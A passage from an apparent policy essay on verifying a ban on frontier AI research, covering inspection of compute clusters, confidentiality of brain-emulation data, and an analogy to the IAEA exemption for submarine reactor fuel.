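The law itself would deter some prohibited research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law, but calls the figure speculative. Inspectors who missed a small secret experiment could also still catch the learning rule it produced. The rule would be most valuable in a large training run, and inspectors review the code on large clusters for unfamiliar methods. This check fails only if the rule is so efficient that it doesn't need a large cluster.

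### Confidential brains and submarine fuel

A project can't open its data to foreign inspectors if the brain is human, because the images and recordings might reveal a patient's illnesses, or eventually memories, and no hospital could allow that. Article VII allows lighter physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, though that provision is meant for military and intelligence facilities. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to protect stored data, such as leaving it with its owner, keeping it in its home country, deleting it after a few days or saving only a small random sample. Early deletion would suit an AI service better than an emulation, because someone may need to check the emulation years later.

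Governments might prefer to take sensitive projects out of inspection altogether, and there is a precedent for this in nuclear law. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard inspection agreement lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw submarine reactor fuel from inspection while it is in military use, although some submarine fuel is enriched enough for a bomb. The country must agree terms with the agency, promise not to make weapons from the fuel and keep the agency informed of the total quantity. Inspection resumes when the fuel returns to civilian use. Brazil and Australia are the first countries to have begun negotiating such terms.

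Critics regard the provision as a loophole because a government could divert the fuel while inspectors were not allowed to look. A similar exemption for chips would be a much worse loophole. When fuel comes back from a submarine, the agency can weigh and analyse it to find out whether any is missing. Counting the chips after a year of confidential brain research would not show whether they had been used to train an AI. A halt could let a laboratory keep its patients' scans from foreign inspectors, but it should still require meters on the chips.
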